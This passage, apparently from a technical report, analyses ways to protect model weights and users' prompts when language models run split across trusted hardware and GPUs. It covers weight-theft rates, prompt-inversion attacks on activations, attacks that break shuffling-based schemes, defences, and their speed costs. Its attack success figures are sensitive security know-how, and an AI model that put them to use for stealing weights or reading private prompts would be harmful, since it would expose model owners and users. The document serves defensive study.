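For text alone, compression raises the chance of escaping detection from 0.2% to 83%. The detection rate is a guess. Compressing the model 32-fold would also damage it noticeably, as the small Qwen2 model's score fell to 48.4% at a similar level. The general conclusion still seems sound, because the time needed falls in proportion to the compression. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may not cope with the amount of data AI systems handle.

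RAND partly allowed for compression by advising developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they look, and to set their limits accordingly. If an attacker could extract data equal to 5% of the weights' full size each year, a copy compressed 16-fold would take 15 months to steal, instead of 20 years for an uncompressed one.

A split can make output limits less useful, because the core is much smaller than the whole model. In another of RAND's examples, a server can output only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a 14-gigabyte model would take four years to leak out. Rank-16 adapters for the model's 224 matrices would total about 59 megabytes and take six days, and a key would take less than a second.

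A core on its own server also has to send out a lot of data as part of its normal work. In the example used for SLIP's speed estimate, the core would send about 37 megabytes of masked activations for a single 32-token input. The core would take up about 57 megabytes, so an intruder could smuggle all of it out in the traffic of two requests. Inspecting that traffic would do little to reveal the theft, because encrypted weights and masked activations both look like random numbers.

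## Does a split that protects the model also protect the user's prompts?

A split that protects the model does not always protect the user's prompts. The company that owns the model wants to keep its weights from the bank that uses it, while the bank wants to keep its documents from the company and from anyone else who runs the hardware. In SLIP, when the protected core runs on the company's server, the bank never gets the strongest patterns in the weights. But the core adds and removes the masks, so it handles the activations in readable form, and the company could use them to work out what the bank's staff typed.

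### Two ways to divide the work

If both parts of the model run on the bank's own computer, the TEE protects the company's weights and the bank's documents don't have to leave the building. In TransLinkGuard, the GPU computes attention on unmasked activations, which doesn't matter as long as the bank owns the GPU. On a rented server, the same design would expose those activations to the cloud provider. The bank also has to trust the company's code inside the TEE not to send the documents anywhere, although the bank could disconnect the computer from the internet.

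Other people who get close to the device may still be a threat. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a model's activations from physical measurements and uses those estimates to recover the gist of the user's prompt.

The other arrangement puts the first few layers on the user's machine and the rest on a remote server. The server receives activations instead of text, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that people typically treat this as enough to keep the text private. The company keeps most of its weights but must give the user the first layers. When volunteers share the work, each gets some of the weights, which is why most such systems run open models, according to *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025).

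### Why activations reveal the text

Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 120,000 takes about 17 bits. The activations for that token might be 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, which is more than enough room to encode it. Image classifiers usually get narrower from layer to layer and lose information about the input. Language models keep the same width throughout, and Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, suspect that this is why their attacks on activations work.

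*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so in principle the activations identify the text exactly. Someone who has the weights can also recover the text in practice by testing guesses for one token at a time, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. This takes at most 6 million tests for a 50-token prompt, whereas testing every possible prompt of that length would take a 254-digit number of tests.

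This method requires the weights of the layers before the cut, which the company running the server already has, and the activations for every token, which the server normally receives for its computation. Stored data can also be enough to recover the prompt. Servers keep a cache of intermediate results (the KV cache) to avoid reprocessing earlier text, and *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a finding that the cache of a single layer is sufficient.

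### Does a deeper cut help?

The user could run more layers before sending anything, in the hope that later activations are more abstract. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama (65 billion weights), Llama 2 (70 billion) and OPT (66 billion). In the paper's setting, several people each run a block of layers. The user runs the first block, and one of the others follows the protocol but tries to read the prompt.

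The table shows their results for airline reviews on the 65-billion-weight Llama, which has 80 layers. The last column counts names and other key terms only if the attacker recovered them completely.

| Layers before the cut | Tokens recovered in the right place | Key terms recovered in full |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| 32 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| 48 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

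With 60 layers before the cut, the attacker recovered 88.4% of the tokens, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was above 90% on medical records and court cases.

If only the user and the company shared the work, a cut after layer 64 would give the user four fifths of the model, and the company could still read most of the prompt. Cutting deeper therefore exposes much more of the model while making the prompt only slightly more private.

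Dong and colleagues found that recovery fell more steeply with depth, but they still did not find a safe depth. They measured recovery with an F1 score, which falls when the attacker misses tokens or adds wrong ones. For short prompts on a 32-layer version of Llama 2, the score was 88% after layer 2, 75% after layer 24 and 56% after the last layer. The attack got 53%, 27% and 4% of the prompts exactly right at those depths. It also worked on long text, recovering a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with a score of 86.88%.

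*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also reports that early layers leak more than later ones. Two of its attacks recovered over 90% of the text, and a third, which worked under tighter limits, recovered over half in most cases.

### Hiding weights from the server

A private adapter on the user's machine is not enough to keep the user's prompts private, though it should make them harder for the server to recover. Qu and colleagues gave the attacker only the public base model and withheld the adapters in the earlier layers, and the attacker still recovered 85% to 90% of the tokens on three fine-tuned models.

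Dong and colleagues got much weaker results when they used Llama 3 as a stand-in for models derived from or related to it. Their best scores were 43% for a medical version of Llama 3 and 31% for Llama 3.1. The two studies used different measures and prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests an attacker needs a fairly close substitute for the real weights.

An attacker can also recover prompts without the weights, by training a second model to translate activations into text. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, this method recovered mental-health questions with a score of 91%. The score was 60% for programming questions, which were less like the training examples.

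### Keeping the last layers too

If the user also keeps the last few layers, the server never sees the model's finished answer. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, found that the server can still recover both the prompt and the answer. In their setting, the user privately fine-tunes the first and last layers, but this changes them so little that the server's original copies are good substitutes. The server also had 50 examples of similar text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the recovered and real text ranged from 0.80 to 0.985 across nine combinations of model and dataset.

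This leak is hard to stop because the server needs meaningful activations to produce a useful answer. Any change that prevents the server from recovering the text may also remove information that the model's layers need.

### Noise and trained defences

Masking avoids that conflict because the TEE removes each mask before the next non-linear step. Saini and colleagues were able to recover weights because masks were reused, and such reuse would presumably expose users' text as well.

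When a server runs many layers in a row, a user who sends it activations can't remove a mask between layers. The user can only add random noise that stays in the activations, so the noise has to be small enough for the model to tolerate. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the attacker recovered 87.7% of the tokens under light noise. Ten times as much noise reduced that only to 79.5% and badly damaged the model's text. Rounding the activations to 8 bits did little to stop the attack, while rounding them to 4 bits sharply reduced recovery but also ruined the text.

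Dong and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%, to measure how much defenses against the attack reduced the model's performance. Adding moderate noise to the model's input lowered its score to below 40%, but the attack worked almost as well as before. Enough noise to stop the attack reduced the score to the level of guessing. Randomly deleting 70% or more of the activations also reduced the score to that level, and the attack still recovered text similar in meaning to the original.

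The trained defences in Gu and colleagues' tests did better. In these defences, the user fine-tunes the layers on their own machine so that the activations contain less information about the prompt, or so that the server's copy of the last layers no longer produces the right answer. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on financial questions. The task score measures how closely the model's answers match reference answers, and the leakage score measures how closely the stolen text matches the real prompts and answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

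| Defence | Task score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.883 |
| Replacing words in the prompt (SanText) | 0.431 | 0.805 |
| Adding noise to the activations (DP-Forward) | 0.533 | 0.850 |
| Removing some of the activations | 0.527 | 0.649 |
| Training the last layers away from the originals (DualGuard) | 0.510 | 0.446 |
| Training activations to carry less of the prompt (MID) | 0.497 | 0.023 |
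| Both kinds of training (ADMI) | 0.515 | 0.014 |

Gu and colleagues both designed ADMI and tested it, using their own attack and earlier ones, none of which targeted ADMI's weaknesses. The weight disguises that researchers later broke had also passed tests of that kind. ADMI worked less well on general instructions, where leakage from one model was still 0.27 and another model's task score fell from 0.220 to 0.155. It also adds computation, which Gu and colleagues warn may make it unsuitable where speed matters.

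*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves that, with its defence, stronger privacy reduces the best performance the model can achieve. The defence's strongest settings made the model's text substantially worse. The experiments used prompts of only 32 tokens, so they don't show how well the defence would protect a long document.

### Shuffled activations

Some designers tried shuffling the activations, since most of the model's steps still work on shuffled numbers. STIP was meant to protect both the model and the prompt this way. The developer shuffles the weights before giving them to a separate company that runs the server, and tells the user which order to use for the input. The server should then be unable to read either the weights or the prompt. Centaur adds secret sharing to this. *PermLLM* (2024) combines shuffling with cryptography and implements this for a model with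 more than 6 billion weights.

In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed that all three schemes expose prompts. They tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Even when the order of the tokens and the numbers within each token's activations were shuffled, they recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the prompts perfectly, depending on the model and layer.

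STIP and Centaur argued that shuffling protects prompts because the number of possible orders is enormous, as TransLinkGuard argued for weights. But shuffling leaves the values unchanged, and the values alone are usually distinctive enough to identify the text. STIP and Centaur also relied on a theorem that shuffled activations are, on average, less correlated with the input than a single number computed from the input would be. Thomas and colleagues reply that even one such number can be enough to tell candidate texts apart, so the theorem doesn't guarantee privacy.

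*Hidden No More* (Pal, 2025) reports that the attack remains effective against various defences based on shuffling and noise. The paper proposes an alternative called Cascade, which divides the prompt's tokens among several computers so that none of them receives the activations for the whole text. It reports that Cascade resists both the new attack and earlier ones. The user has to trust the computers' operators not to combine what they receive.

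In *OSNIP* (2026), the user's machine disguises the prompt with a secret key before sending it to the server. The user has to trust a third party to build the software that does this.

### Designs that protect both sides

A split can protect both the weights and the prompts on a rented server if the GPU holds only public weights and receives only masked activations. LoRATEE comes close, but the user would have to encrypt the prompt before sending it to the TEE, and the TEE would have to use fresh masks and keep the attention step hidden from the GPU. Multi-party computation can also protect both the weights and the prompts if the servers hold them as secret shares, but it is much slower.

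The simplest design puts the whole model in a remote TEE that includes a confidential GPU. Dong and colleagues recommend this design after finding that protecting individual layers doesn't work. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype in which the user's computer checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPU before sending an encrypted prompt. The checks took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. After that, the protection reduced requests per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion weights, but only 0.3% for one with 32 billion.

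| Design | What the model's owner must trust | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Split model on the user's own device | A TEE that the user can physically attack, and any disguise on the exposed weights | The owner's code not to send the text elsewhere |
| Public weights on a server's GPU, private adapter in its TEE | The TEE and its code | The same TEE and code, including the masks |
| Weights and prompts in shares on two servers | The operators not to combine their shares | The same operators |
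| Whole model in a remote TEE | The chip makers and the code in the TEE | The same chip makers and code |

The last design doesn't require the owner and the user to trust each other, but both need to know what the code in the TEE does. The owner can publish that code without the weights. The user can then inspect the code for anything that stores or forwards prompts, and use attestation to check that the server is running the same code. Users couldn't fully do this with Biderman and colleagues' prototype because it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the software that runs the virtual machine is closed-source. They had to trust Microsoft as well as Nvidia and AMD.

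## What does splitting cost in speed, memory and upkeep?

Splitting a language model slows it down mainly because the two parts have to wait for each other. The model produces one token at a time, and each layer needs the output of the layer before it. The GPU usually sits idle while the TEE works on a layer, and both are idle while the activations travel between them.

Nayan and colleagues add up the time a split model spends on the GPU, in the enclave, on the ordinary processor and on transfers. The transfers have a fixed delay as well as a cost that depends on the amount of data, so the time for one token is roughly

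GPU time + TEE time + (round trips × delay) + (data ÷ speed of the link).

A round trip is two crossings, one in each direction. The delay is the time even a tiny message takes to make a round trip.

### Working through one case

Llama 3 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers. Suppose each layer needs one exchange between the TEE and the GPU. The TEE sends 14,336 masked numbers, and the GPU multiplies them by a matrix and returns 4,096 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the two transfer about 74 kilobytes per layer, or 2.4 megabytes per token.

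If both parts are in the same machine and a round trip takes 0.1 milliseconds, the 32 round trips add 3.2 milliseconds per token. Over a network where a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, they add 640 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 1.5 tokens a second. For comparison, a fast data-centre GPU takes roughly 5 milliseconds per token to read this model's weights from its memory.

A design that masks the input to every weight matrix needs more exchanges. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) built one for models with public weights. They combine matrices that share an input, which cuts the round trips per layer from seven to four. Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and one more matrix at the end, then needs 257 round trips per token instead of 449. By the same count, the smaller Llama 3 would need 129 and exchange about 9.4 megabytes per token.

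The table compares the two designs, assuming the link inside the machine carries 25 gigabytes a second and the network carries 1 gigabit a second.

| Design | Link | Delay per token | Time to move the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange per layer | Same machine | 3.2 ms | 0.1 ms |
| One exchange per layer | Network | 640 ms | 19 ms |
| Every weight matrix | Same machine | 12.9 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Every weight matrix | Network | 2,580 ms | 76 ms |

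In each row, the delay is about 30 times the time needed to move the data, so adding capacity without reducing the delay would hardly help. If a design exchanges activations in every layer, its two parts can be in the same machine, or perhaps in neighbouring machines in a data centre. A bank's computer and a company's server in another city are too far apart.

Even 0.1 milliseconds may be too low an estimate. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds for each transfer from the GPU to the ordinary processor, and less than 0.01 milliseconds from the enclave to the GPU. At those speeds, 129 round trips would take 26 to 40 milliseconds, several times as long as the GPU's own work.

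Merbaum and colleagues also have a mode that checks the server's work but doesn't hide the prompt. The server runs the whole model and streams its intermediate results to the user's computer, so each request needs only one round trip. A laptop got 7 to 15 tokens a second from the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 this way, over a connection with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. If the prompt were also hidden, network delay alone would add 2.6 seconds per token over that connection, even for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the prompt only over low-delay links, such as those between GPUs in a data centre.

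### Long prompts, batches and stored attention

Bandwidth causes most of the network wait before the first word of an answer, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens still needs only 32 round trips in the first design, but they carry 2.4 gigabytes. Moving that much data over the network takes 19 seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds of delay. For each later word, delay again causes most of the network wait.

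Servers usually process many users' requests in one batch, because the GPU can read each weight once and use it for every request. A round trip can also carry the activations for the whole batch. If 32 requests share the network in the first design, each step includes 0.64 seconds of delay plus about 0.6 seconds to move the data. Each user then gets only about 0.8 tokens a second, but the server produces about 26 in total.

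Batching helps the TEE less than the GPU. The TEE has to mask, unmask and process each request's activations separately, so its work grows with the batch, while the GPU's time rises much more slowly. A split model is therefore likely to slow down more than an unprotected one as batches grow. Chrapek and colleagues found that larger batches reduced the relative overhead when the whole model was in a TEE. For a split model, Nayan and colleagues found that the extra energy used changed little between batches of one and eight, but they tested only one layer.

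The KV cache also takes up secure memory if the attention step has to stay private. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, a 2026 paper on cloud services, a confidential virtual machine holds the cache and sends only masked activations to the GPU. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. An 8,000-token conversation needs about a gigabyte, and a TEE with 128 megabytes would fill up after fewer than 1,000 tokens.

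The TEE's computation also grows as the conversation gets longer. After 1,000 tokens, the attention step for each new token takes about 3% as many multiplications as all the weight matrices together, and after 8,000 tokens it takes more than a quarter as many. A split that leaves attention in the TEE may therefore be fast in a test with short prompts but slow on a long document such as a contract.

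Splitting also limits a common way to speed up GPUs. Modern software fuses several steps into one GPU program, so the GPU can, for example, multiply by a matrix and apply the non-linear function without writing the result to its main memory in between. No program can fuse steps on opposite sides of the boundary, so if the non-linear function runs in the TEE, the GPU has to stop after the multiplication, write out the result and wait for the TEE's output. Merbaum and colleagues could still combine matrices that share an input.

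### Masks, integers and extra memory

Even without any delay, the TEE needs time to mask the activations and correct the results, so outsourcing the multiplication of a small matrix takes longer than doing it locally. Merbaum and colleagues measured this work on a single processor thread, including their check on the server's answers. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, it took 0.41 milliseconds, compared with 0.25 for multiplying locally. With 2,048 rows and columns it was faster than multiplying locally, and with 16,384 it took 7.27 milliseconds instead of 135.

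These figures use a faster way of making masks. The usual method requires the TEE to multiply each new mask by the whole weight matrix. Saini and colleagues estimate that this would take nearly a second per layer for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Merbaum and colleagues instead multiply a large public table by the weights once, in advance. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the TEE makes a mask by secretly choosing 157 of the table's 32,768 columns and mixing them in random proportions. It can then undo the mask by mixing the same 157 columns of the precomputed product, which takes about 640,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

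These columns mask every direction, unlike the small stocks of masks that Saini and colleagues attacked. Their security is weaker than that of truly random masks because it depends on an assumption related to learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem. The method also needs a lot of memory. In the tests on single matrices, the precomputed tables for masking and checking together held 16 times as many numbers as the matrix.

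Exact masking also requires rounding the weights and activations to integers. Merbaum and colleagues round each weight to 8 bits, using a separate scale for each row of the matrix. They choose the scale of the activations so that no result can exceed the range of their 31-bit prime. The TEE converts the results back to ordinary numbers after every multiplication, so the integers don't keep growing from layer to layer. The rounding had only a small effect, changing perplexity by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4. Masking also increases the amount of data sent, because a masked number takes four bytes and an activation normally takes two.

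Amulet avoids most crossings between trusted hardware and the GPU by having the GPU compute on disguised numbers throughout, but Mao and colleagues found that this takes more storage. The disguised version of ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 megabytes, and ResNet-152 from 223 to 677. Floating-point errors also built up in larger models, reaching 0.017 in the outputs of the largest GPT-2. An extra normalisation step at the end reduced them to less than one millionth.

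### Measured slowdowns

Zhou and colleagues timed each stage of ArrowCloak on one layer of BERT with an input of 768 tokens. The layer took 923 milliseconds in total, and the GPU was computing for only 6 of them. Recovering the results in the TEE took 461 milliseconds, moving data took 390, and applying the disguise took 67.

Better software could probably reduce these times greatly, because the Python prototype sent data through sockets, a general-purpose way for programs to exchange messages. A table of BERT's activations for 768 tokens is 2.4 megabytes, and a modern internal bus could move ten such tables in about a millisecond, so most of the 390 milliseconds must come from the software.

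Even a single boundary can add a noticeable delay. In *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025), the user's machine runs only the embedding layer, in an SGX enclave, and a server runs the rest. This took about 0.7 seconds longer than the same arrangement without protection, mostly because of SGX's encryption. *MirageNet* (2026) compares its disguise for image classifiers with GroupCover, using the same TEE and GPU baseline for both.

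| Reported by | What they ran | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Amulet on image classifiers, BERT and GPT-2 | Unprotected laptop GPU | 2.8 to 4.8 times as long |
| Nayan and colleagues | SecureInfer on a four-layer Llama 2 | Unprotected RTX 4090 | 2.06 times as long |
| *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* | Embedding layer in SGX, Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Same split without protection | 29% and 38% longer |
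| *MirageNet* | Its own disguise and GroupCover | TEE and GPU baseline | 72% and 56% of the throughput |

The baselines differ too much to rank these systems. The SecureInfer baseline also looks slow, since 17.40 tokens a second is poor for an RTX 4090 running only four layers. SecureInfer's split would probably compare much worse against well-tuned software.

In tests by Mao and colleagues on one laptop, Amulet was 1.5 to 3 times faster than earlier splits, including TEESlice and TSQP. They replaced TSQP's integer arithmetic with floating-point arithmetic so that all the systems did the same calculations, which may have removed some of TSQP's advantage. Amulet's lead in the non-linear steps shrank as inputs grew.

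Merbaum and colleagues compared their system, Maverick, with Chiang and colleagues' MOSAIC on Qwen2.5-72B with Nvidia H200 GPUs. Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster while using one untrusted GPU instead of three. Its trusted side needed 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, compared with 43 for MOSAIC. But Maverick prepared its masks before the request, while MOSAIC made them during it. Unlike Maverick, MOSAIC also hides the weights from the untrusted GPUs, so much of the difference comes from protecting the model.

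### Microcontrollers

On the small chips in sensors and appliances, the main limit is memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a board with 64 kilobytes of secure memory and 192 kilobytes of ordinary memory. The paper's image classifier takes up 76 kilobytes, so it doesn't fit in the secure memory.

Kiri and colleagues instead lock part of the ordinary memory while it holds private weights:

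1. A small program in the secure world blocks all other software from a region of ordinary memory and decrypts the private layers into it.
2. When a request arrives, this program checks that the user has permission and hasn't reached the limit on queries.
3. It turns off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor, then unlocks the region and runs the model.
4. When the model finishes, the program erases the working memory, locks the region again and turns interrupts back on.

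The chip has only one processor core, so no other software can run while the protected region is unlocked. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a 1,161-millisecond run, or 0.07%. Setting up the protected region took another 77 milliseconds and registering a user's permission took 457, but neither is needed for every query. Producing a signed proof of the result took another 230 milliseconds.

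Running the model stops the device from responding to anything else for more than a second, which would be unacceptable in some control systems. Kiri and colleagues exclude attacks that use side channels or deliberate hardware faults, although the attacker may have physical access to the device.

In the test, only the last three layers were private. In larger image classifiers, that choice failed badly against thieves who had a public checkpoint. The system can also treat the whole model as private. This classifier is only 76 kilobytes and would leave more than half of the ordinary memory free for activations and other software, so hiding only part of it may be unnecessary.

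### Keeping a split model running

Every line of code in the TEE could give an attacker a way in. Kiri and colleagues point out that a split model often needs a complete library for running neural networks in the secure world, where a bug could also expose the device's other keys. Keeping that library outside the secure world reduced the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. The secure code also stays the same when the owner changes the model, so the owner can test that code thoroughly just once.

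Changing the keys that disguise the weights means disguising every weight again. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, applying one disguise to a matrix with about 590,000 weights took between 0.8 and 11 milliseconds, depending on the type of disguise. At that rate, disguising a model with 8 billion weights would take between 11 seconds and two and a half minutes, and the TEE would then have to send 16 gigabytes to the GPU. Frequent key changes therefore interrupt the service, and with the lightweight disguises they can also help a thief.

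Updating the model takes more work than changing a key. The owner has to deliver the new weights, and any mask corrections computed from the old weights become useless. Preparing the tables for one matrix with 16,384 rows and columns took 273 seconds on a single thread in Merbaum and colleagues' system. Updating a private adapter is much easier because the public base and its tables stay the same. If the update also changes the code in the TEE, everyone who relies on attestation has to learn which new code to accept.

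Splitting a model also makes faults harder to diagnose. Engineers can't inspect the memory of a working TEE, and the activations they can read on the GPU may be masked. Small differences between processors can also cause problems. In Merbaum and colleagues' checking mode, the user's computer has to reproduce the server's non-linear steps bit for bit. Standard mathematical libraries don't guarantee this, so the team rebuilt those steps from five basic operations that give the same result on any standard processor.

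If the protected core fails, the exposed part can't produce correct answers. When the core is on the company's server, a network failure at the bank stops the model even if the bank's computer is working. The company could run spare cores, but each one gives thieves another target. A core that restarts also loses any KV cache it held, so it has to process the users' conversations again.

In Kiri and colleagues' system, a reset in the middle of a run could leave private weights unprotected in ordinary memory. They propose erasing that memory every time the device starts, before any other software can read it.

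## Is it better to put the whole model inside trusted hardware?

Putting the whole model inside trusted hardware is usually better on a server with a confidential GPU, because the model runs at close to normal speed and the owner doesn't have to decide which weights an attacker may see. The main objection is that the model's protection then depends entirely on the hardware, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly broken server TEEs, in several cases with equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. But most splits depend on the same hardware, and a thief who breaks the TEE usually gets both parts of a model split on one machine.

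### How a confidential GPU works

A confidential GPU can't protect a model by itself. As *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, it has to work with a TEE on the main processor, such as a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP. If the bank had such a server, the company could install its model like this:

1. The company encrypts the whole model and sends it to the bank.
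2. The bank's server starts a confidential virtual machine and puts the GPU into its confidential mode, in which the rest of the machine should not be able to read the GPU's memory.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report. According to Nvidia, the GPU signs with a private key that the factory fuses into the chip and that no software can read.
4. A verification service compares both reports with reference values for approved hardware and software.
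5. If they match, a program called a key broker sends the decryption key into the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU then runs every layer.

Putting the whole model inside trusted hardware keeps the activations inside too, so this design needs no masks or weight obfuscation. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they encrypt the data they exchange. Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers can link up to eight GPUs in this way. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that one B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Eight therefore have nearly 1.5 terabytes, which is enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A model that needs more than one server is harder to protect, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that case.

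### What it costs in speed

In July 2026, Nvidia reported that models on its newest GPUs kept "up to 98%" of their normal performance in confidential mode. Its table covers one model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, at 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary. The table doesn't show how much longer users wait for the first word.

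Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, got similar results on B200s after tuning the software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, found a larger loss in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, which tested an older GPU, the H100, rented from Google Cloud. The paper reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as shares of the protected system's speed. The table below gives them as shares of the unprotected system's speed, which makes the losses 15.0% and 17.5%.

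| Reported by | What they ran | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights, B300 server | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, tuned, four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with standard software, untuned | 35% to 39% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Mistral, 7 billion weights, one H100 | 15.0% |
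| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Qwen3, 30 billion weights, one H100 | 17.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 3 billion weights, H100, small batches | About 28.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 8 billion weights, H100, small batches | About 4.6% |

The GPU does arithmetic just as fast in confidential mode, but communication between the processor and the GPU is slower. The processor has to send each task through an encrypted channel, which Asad and Grunseid found raised the time per task from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. They also imitated a 36-layer language model, which needs about 181 tasks for each step of text generation. When the processor sent the tasks one at a time, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When it recorded all the tasks in advance and submitted them together, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

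This explains why small models often slow down more, because the GPU finishes each of their tasks quickly and the fixed delay is a larger share of the total time. It also explains why untuned software performs so badly. Standard software normally copies each new token back to the processor while other work continues, but in confidential mode that copy can hold up everything else. Both problems have software fixes. Wang, Waqas and Smith didn't trace the cause of their slowdown, so it is unclear how much tuning would reduce it.

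The effect of large batches is less clear. Asad and Grunseid argue that the fixed delay matters less as batches grow, but Biderman and colleagues saw the overhead rise significantly with batches of 32 or more. Wang, Waqas and Smith found that the larger of their two models reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. They suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity. They also found that the wait for the first word was 22% longer for Mistral and 28% longer for Qwen3.

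Tuning can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. This slows training more than answering queries, because GPUs exchange a lot of data during training. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Loading a model also takes longer, since the encrypted link carries only about 10 gigabytes a second, so a 140-gigabyte model needs at least 14 seconds to reach a single GPU. Confidential mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could leak protected data.

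Even the less favourable H100 results look good beside the splits that hide private weights, such as SecureInfer, which roughly halved the GPU's speed.

### Whole models on phones

Phones don't have confidential GPUs, and their secure memory is usually far too small for a language model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) runs whole language models in Arm's TrustZone by borrowing ordinary memory only while the model is needed.

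An 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, stored at one byte per weight, takes up 7.9 gigabytes. TrustZone would need 11.6 seconds to prepare this model from scratch, and the main processor would then need another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. TZ-LLM reduces the first delay by loading and decrypting the weights in the order the model uses them, so the early layers can start while the later ones are still loading. TZ-LLM also keeps some weights ready for the next request if the device has memory to spare.

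To reduce the second delay, TZ-LLM lets the secure world and ordinary apps take turns using the device's AI accelerator. It moves only the part of the accelerator's driver that starts secure jobs, about 1,000 lines, into the secure world, since moving the entire driver would add more than 60,000 lines of trusted code. The ordinary driver still schedules the jobs, and TZ-LLM checks each one.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on an Orange Pi, a single-board computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The wait for the first word was 76% to 91% shorter than when everything ran in TrustZone without these improvements. Compared with an unprotected model that also had to load from storage, the wait was 5% to 28% longer and text generation was 1.3% to 4.9% slower.

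An unprotected model that was already in memory started much sooner than TZ-LLM. Wang, Shi and colleagues put TZ-LLM's overhead against this baseline at 2.5 to 3.7 times for short chats, and at 8% to 21% for two other sets of tasks with longer prompts. But keeping the model in memory all the time isn't very practical on a phone, since even expensive phones have at most 24 gigabytes for everything. Other apps slowed down by up to 6.7% while TZ-LLM was acquiring memory.

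The paper argues that splitting a model works poorly on phones. Most methods of disguising weights don't work with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is often the only way to fit a language model on a phone. TSQP supports quantization, but the owner has to train the model specially. TEESlice requires the owner to change the model.

TZ-LLM isn't designed to stop physical attacks on memory or known side channels. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who opens the device and reads its memory chips could recover the weights. TZ-LLM also requires changes to both the ordinary operating system and the secure one. An app developer can't normally make those changes, so the phone's maker would have to adopt the design.

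### Tying the key to approved hardware

Before it can release a key, a key broker needs rules for which machines and software may receive it and for how long. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE proposed a standard format for these rules, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

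The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the software and hardware that may unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker both sign it. When the bank's server requests the key, the broker sends a random, single-use challenge. The virtual machine then creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and returns an attestation report that covers the challenge, the virtual machine's software and the new public key. If everything matches the manifest and nobody has revoked the certificates, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this virtual machine can read it.

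The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The temporary keys stop an attacker from forwarding a report from someone else's approved machine, because the attacker couldn't read the reply.

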